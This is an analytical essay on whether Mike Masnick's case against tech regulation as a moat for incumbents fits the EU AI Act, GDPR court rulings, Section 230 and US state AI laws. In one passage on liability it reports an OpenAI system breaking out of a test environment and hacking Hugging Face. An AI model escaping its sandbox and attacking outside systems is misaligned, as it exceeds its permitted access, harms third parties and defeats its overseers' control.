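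The question is fairer when asked of the DMA than of the DSA, which mainly governs how platforms handle content. But the fixed-cost argument hardly applies to the DMA. Its duties bind only "gatekeepers", a handful of companies with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and a very large turnover or market value, so a start-up pays nothing to comply. Those duties had applied for little more than two years when Masnick wrote, a short time to build a rival to Google. Some of his usual allies think the problem is too little regulation. In Deeplinks' *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, criticises the Commission for not making large social networks interoperate with smaller ones. Masnick also wants open networks, but he has more faith in voluntary standards.

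### Applying the argument to the AI Act

Masnick has not made this case against the AI Act in any known signed post. His August 2026 attack on the marking rule is about people falsely accused of cheating. He comes closest when he quotes The Economist on OpenAI's compliance staff and the EU's boasts about regulating AI. The discussion below applies his reasoning to the Act without assuming that he would do the same.

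The GDPR comparison is weakest for the most powerful models. The AI Act's heaviest duties on general-purpose models start at 10^25 operations of training compute. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $14 million for one training run. A company with that much to spend can usually afford to hire a few people to assess risks and write reports.

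The threshold does apply to at least one European challenger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the French company Mistral passed it in 2024 with Mistral Large 2. Mistral therefore has the same duties as Google with a small fraction of its revenue. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

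Open-source developers get more relief. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned or covered by the transparency rules in Article 50. The last exception matters for Masnick. A small company that releases an open-source writing assistant avoids almost all of the Act's other rules but must still meet the transparency rules, including the duty to mark text. Marking text needn't cost much, since Google has published the code for its text watermark and anyone can reuse it. But users of open-source software can delete the step that adds the mark, so the money the company spends on it may achieve very little.

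His argument is strongest for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, where a company has to do a lot of work before its first sale. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a European Parliament briefing, reports that the Commission originally expected this work to cost a company €10,000 at most, and has since accepted that several of its cost estimates may be too low. A 2021 study for the Commission, led by Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS, estimated a cost of €193,000 to €330,000 for one item alone, setting up a quality management system from scratch, which means documenting procedures for testing, record-keeping and fixing faults.

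The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used such figures to estimate that a high-risk system would cost a small business up to €400,000. Renda and colleagues objected that many companies already have a quality system and that most AI is not high-risk. Both objections are reasonable, but neither applies to a start-up that sells recruitment software and has no quality system. With a turnover of €2 million, it would spend roughly 10% to 17% of a year's sales on one, compared with 10% for the small firm in the invented example. An established maker of medical devices, which needs a quality system under other laws anyway, would pay far less. Companies already used to regulation would therefore have an advantage, and that may favour Siemens rather than Google.

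The EU has tried to ease the burden of compliance on smaller firms. Small and medium-sized firms may use simplified technical documentation, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* also lists priority access to regulatory sandboxes and capped fines among the concessions. The July 2026 amendments extended these to "small mid-caps", which ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in turnover. ACT, a trade group for small software firms that has received much of its funding from Apple, says the changes address several of its members' concerns but leave gaps.

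The extension to small mid-caps seems to be worth little, by the Commission's own figures. The Commission expected its proposed amendments to save €429.5 million a year, of which only €2.5 million came from including these firms. More than half came from relaxing the duty to train staff in AI, which applied to large companies as well. Niestadt reports that small firms had mostly asked for guidance and support tools instead of changes to the law. Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk rules affect competition, because the first of them won't apply until December 2027.

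Cheaper paperwork also won't stop customers from dropping small vendors, as they did in 2018. A personnel department choosing recruitment software has its own duties under the Act and may pick a famous supplier to be safe. In principle, the conformity assessment gives a start-up a way to prove itself that small advertising firms lacked under the GDPR. But for recruitment and most other listed uses, the maker carries out the assessment itself, so a cautious buyer may not be convinced.

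The sandboxes could help more here. Small firms normally get in free, and the authority in charge must give them written proof of what they did there if they ask for it. It can't fine them under the Act for mistakes made while following its guidance in good faith. But member states have until August 2027 to open one, and if a country takes until then, a recruitment start-up there would have four months to use it before the high-risk rules apply.

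## European rules as a model for the United States

Masnick prefers the American approach in Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. Under that law, a website generally isn't liable for unlawful material its users post, though the users themselves are. If someone lies about a neighbour on a local forum, the neighbour can sue the author but not the forum. The forum doesn't have to read posts before they appear, and it can delete some without becoming responsible for the rest.

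EU law gives websites less protection. Since 2000, the E-Commerce Directive has protected a host only until it learns of illegal content, after which it must act quickly, and the DSA keeps that rule. In Techdirt's *EU’s Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025), Masnick calls this a lower standard than Section 230 but says it is still generally meant to put liability on the speaker. He thinks the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since undermined that standard in two rulings.

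### Russmedia and the false advertisement

In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement on the Romanian classifieds site Publi24 that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and phone number. The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, and a second ruled for Russmedia because it was merely a host. A third asked the CJEU for guidance, according to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025).

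The CJEU answered in December 2025 that Russmedia was a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning that it helped decide why and how to use the personal data in the advertisement. Such a site must identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as claims about someone's sex life, before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described, and otherwise refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The exemption for hosts is no defence. For an advertisement like this one, the three approaches compare as follows:

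| Approach | Must the site check before publication? | Can it be liable after prompt removal? | Can it be liable if it ignores a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | No | No | Generally no |
| EU hosting exemption | No | No | Yes |
| GDPR after Russmedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Masnick wrote that the ruling made it "effectively impossible" to run any site with user-generated content in the EU, and that sites appeared to be strictly liable for sensitive data in users' posts. The judgment's operative part, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-492/23* (2025), is narrower. It concerns advertisements on online marketplaces and requires "appropriate" measures, not perfect results. Woods (2025) points out in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the court did not make sites strictly liable when others copy their content. Masnick also says the court found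 Russmedia liable, but it only interpreted EU law and left the verdict to the Romanian court. He later described the ruling as in effect "a ban on anonymous speech", but the identity check applies only to advertisements with sensitive data.

These limits may not hold in practice. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford whom Masnick quotes in his post, thinks the ruling probably requires Publi24 to review every advertisement. In *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (2026), she finds none of the arguments for confining the ruling entirely convincing on its own. The court treated Publi24 as a controller partly because it sorted advertisements into categories and had broad terms of service, and many sites do both. Sensitive data could include a Reddit post that discloses someone's HIV status, or one that wishes a named person a happy Diwali. Woods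 is calmer and sees the ruling as building on earlier cases, but she too thinks its reasoning could apply to other kinds of platform. Masnick exaggerates what the court ordered, but he is right that it puts pressure on sites to screen what users post.

He also wrote that no platform, however large, could do the screening. If so, the ruling would be as bad for Facebook as for Publi24. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, expects the biggest platforms to cope by reusing filters they already run, while smaller rivals struggle. She suggests that Facebook Marketplace could replace local classifieds sites within five years. Her account is more plausible than Masnick's claim of impossibility, and much closer to his own fixed-cost argument about the GDPR.

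The case also shows a weakness in his preferred approach. Masnick says any legal claim should target whoever created the advertisement, but that person was never identified. Under Section 230, the woman would have had nobody to sue, and the site could generally have left the advertisement up. The EU's older rule gave Russmedia a reason to take the advertisement down quickly without requiring the site to inspect everything first.

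### WebGroup and recommended content

The second ruling, in June 2026, joined two French cases. WebGroup and another Czech company challenged age checks on their pornographic websites. Coyote System, which makes a driving app, challenged a ban on relaying users' warnings about certain roadside police checks.

Masnick summarizes the CJEU as saying that age-verification mandates "are fine", but the court's *Information society services* (2026) sets conditions. France can impose age checks on a company based in another EU country only through a decision aimed at that particular service. Except in urgent cases, it must first notify the European Commission and ask the other country to act.

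He is more worried about the part on liability. The court held that a host loses its exemption if it has control over users' information, and that using an algorithm to determine whether, how and in what order to pass the information on counts as control. Masnick reads the ruling as suggesting that any website with algorithmic recommendations should be liable for what it recommends.

That is a fair reading of the court's words, and some specialists are equally alarmed. In *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, FitzGerald (2026) writes that the ruling on its face "eviscerates" Europe's equivalent of Section 230. Schmon (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns of collateral damage to free expression. Sousa (2026) is more cautious in *CJEU*, a summary for the European Audiovisual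 Observatory, and says only that such a provider "may" be unable to rely on the exemption.

But losing the exemption doesn't make a company liable for everything it recommends. A claimant still has to show that the company broke some other law, such as defamation law. The ruling interprets the E-Commerce Directive, and it is unsettled how far it carries over to the DSA. In a 2021 case that Keller discusses, the same court let YouTube keep its exemption even though it recommended videos based on users' profiles. National judges could use that case to read WebGroup narrowly, but a small company would be taking a risk by assuming that they will.

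Masnick argues that a recommendation is only an opinion about what to look at next, from software that can't tell whether content is true. If recommending became a legal risk, he says, only companies like Google, Meta and TikTok could afford to do it. This would hurt European start-ups and Bluesky (he sits on its board), where anyone can build and share an algorithm. Hof (2026), in *The Algorithm, Singular*, also finds the ruling hard to apply to open social networks.

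Calling a recommendation an opinion can also work against the platform, because the opinion is then the platform's own. A US appeals court reasoned similarly in 2024 when it held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. The case concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge" that the app had shown her.

Masnick faults the court in WebGroup for upsetting a compromise that European legislators had reached after a long process. He doesn't blame the legislators, and writes that the DSA "mostly got the equation right" on platform liability, though he thinks it should have protected hosts more. For American legislators, Russmedia is a warning that a broad privacy law can override more specific rules on speech. Neither ruling shows that the AI Act itself would be a bad model.

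### Licences for AI models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate committee that a new federal agency could license powerful AI models. Masnick responded in the Techdirt article *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. He argued that big companies often welcome regulation once they fear new competitors, because small firms can't afford to comply. He noted that Mark Zuckerberg had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight. A leaked Google memo had just argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers, and a licensing requirement could give them one.

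The suspicion was reasonable, but a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. Established airlines may be glad that safety certification keeps out cheap competitors, but it also makes passengers safer. Altman also told the senators that the law should not hold back small companies and open-source developers. Masnick wrote that he was not saying there should be "no rules at all", only that people should be sceptical when chief executives ask for them.

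Some Trump officials later made the same argument. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

### Masnick against the Trump administration

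The administration then intervened in AI far more than Vance's speech had suggested. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the administration asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its most powerful models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

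Masnick attacked this in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, mainly targeting Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists who had backed Trump in 2024 and accused the Biden administration of holding back AI. Masnick wrote that Trump had now gone much further than Biden ever proposed, and that he could find no sign that the two investors regretted their choice. He concluded that they had wanted access and power all along. Masnick strongly disagreed with some of Biden's decisions on technology, but he defended the complexity of Biden's approach because the issues are complex.

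Masnick therefore doesn't simply side with deregulation. He quotes Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's original AI policy, as saying that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get a model approved. This is a good argument for written rules. Masnick doesn't make the comparison, but the AI Act, whatever its faults, publishes its thresholds and deadlines in advance, so companies can read them without needing access to the president.

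### Anthropic and open-weight models

A month later Masnick discussed Anthropic, which had refused to sign an open letter defending open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he opposed banning such models but wanted mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wanted action against Chinese companies that use distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

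Masnick thinks the demand for safety testing doesn't fit with the demand for a crackdown on distillation. He says a test would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it, so the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He calls safety testing "obviously important", but fears that a legal mandate would become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies could manage. He says vetting technologies in advance has tended not to work well, and that the US has usually let a technology proceed and dealt with its dangers along the way.

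His point about distillation depends on the tests reaching every model. An American law can stop an American company from selling an untested model, but it can't stop a laboratory in Beijing from putting one online for anyone to download. Amodei believes distillation helps China catch up. If it helps such a laboratory build dangerous models sooner, restricting it could improve safety where tests cannot. Masnick is probably right that the restriction would also protect Anthropic from competition.

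He gives no examples of failed pre-vetting, and there are well-known successes. Regulators approve medicines and airliners before the public uses them. This is expensive and slow, but few people would want to go back to finding dangers only after people have been hurt or killed.

Masnick doesn't mention Europe in any of these three posts on AI, and he has no known post on SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. When he does connect the two continents, he applies an American argument to Europe, writing in his WebGroup post that his defence of Section 230 holds equally in the EU. Readers therefore have to infer his case against copying the AI Act from his views on other laws.

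### When liability comes too late

The main objection to relying on liability after the fact is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in the 1980s. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million test that removed the danger would prevent $1 billion of expected damage, but the company would still save money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance would help, but that is also a rule the company must meet in advance.

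Some harm is also hard to reverse, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Masnick argues that openness helps people find and fix security flaws faster, which is often true of open-source software, but anyone who prefers the dangerous version of a model can keep it.

He regards Amodei's warnings about engineered viruses as fear-mongering without much evidence, but the evidence on hacking is harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave Microsoft and other organisations access to Mythos before any general release so that they could fix their software. In April 2026 alone, the model found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-management product, according to a ProPublica report that Techdirt republished. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have searched for the same flaws, and a lawsuit months later would have done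 little for a hospital whose records they had stolen. Anthropic waited even though no law required it to, but a competitor might not.

Section 230 is also an awkward model for AI companies because it protects a service from liability for what someone else wrote. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law doesn't cover generative AI. Masnick's principle that the violator should pay could therefore make OpenAI liable when ChatGPT generates a false accusation about someone.

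It's less clear who the violator is when an AI agent acts on its own. In 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Techdirt's coverage explains that the federal hacking law probably doesn't apply, because it requires intentional access and no person had decided to break in. Other laws may still cover such a case, but a rule that puts liability on the wrongdoer works badly if no one legally counts as the wrongdoer.

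### Narrower laws than the AI Act

American states have tried an approach between Section 230 and the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is a first for a state law.

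These laws largely avoid Masnick's objection about moats. The duty to publish a safety framework in California and New York applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups are exempt. None of the three states requires developers to get a licence like the one Altman proposed. The laws also don't cover recruitment software or most of the other everyday uses that the AI Act regulates. California has a separate law on marking AI-generated images, audio and video, but it doesn't cover text, which Masnick objects to marking. He could still say that a published framework may be little more than paperwork, and the audits in Illinois should give some idea of whether that's true.

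The law professors Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, also advise against copying the European law, which they call "not well-designed to be exported". They are worried about deregulation in both Europe and the United States, and their reasons have little to do with start-ups. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards within, because it leaves so much to Europe's private standards bodies. They think this reliance threatens the Act's substance and legitimacy. An American state that copied the text would have to find a substitute for those bodies. Its courts might also read the same words differently, because European judges rely heavily on a law's stated purposes, while American judges often give little weight to comparable material.

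Kaminski and Selbst also point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, even though its stated aims include protecting their fundamental rights. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a hiring program has to find another law to claim damages under. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims over AI easier, but dropped it in 2025. An American legislature borrowing the Act's checks on hiring software could add a right to sue.
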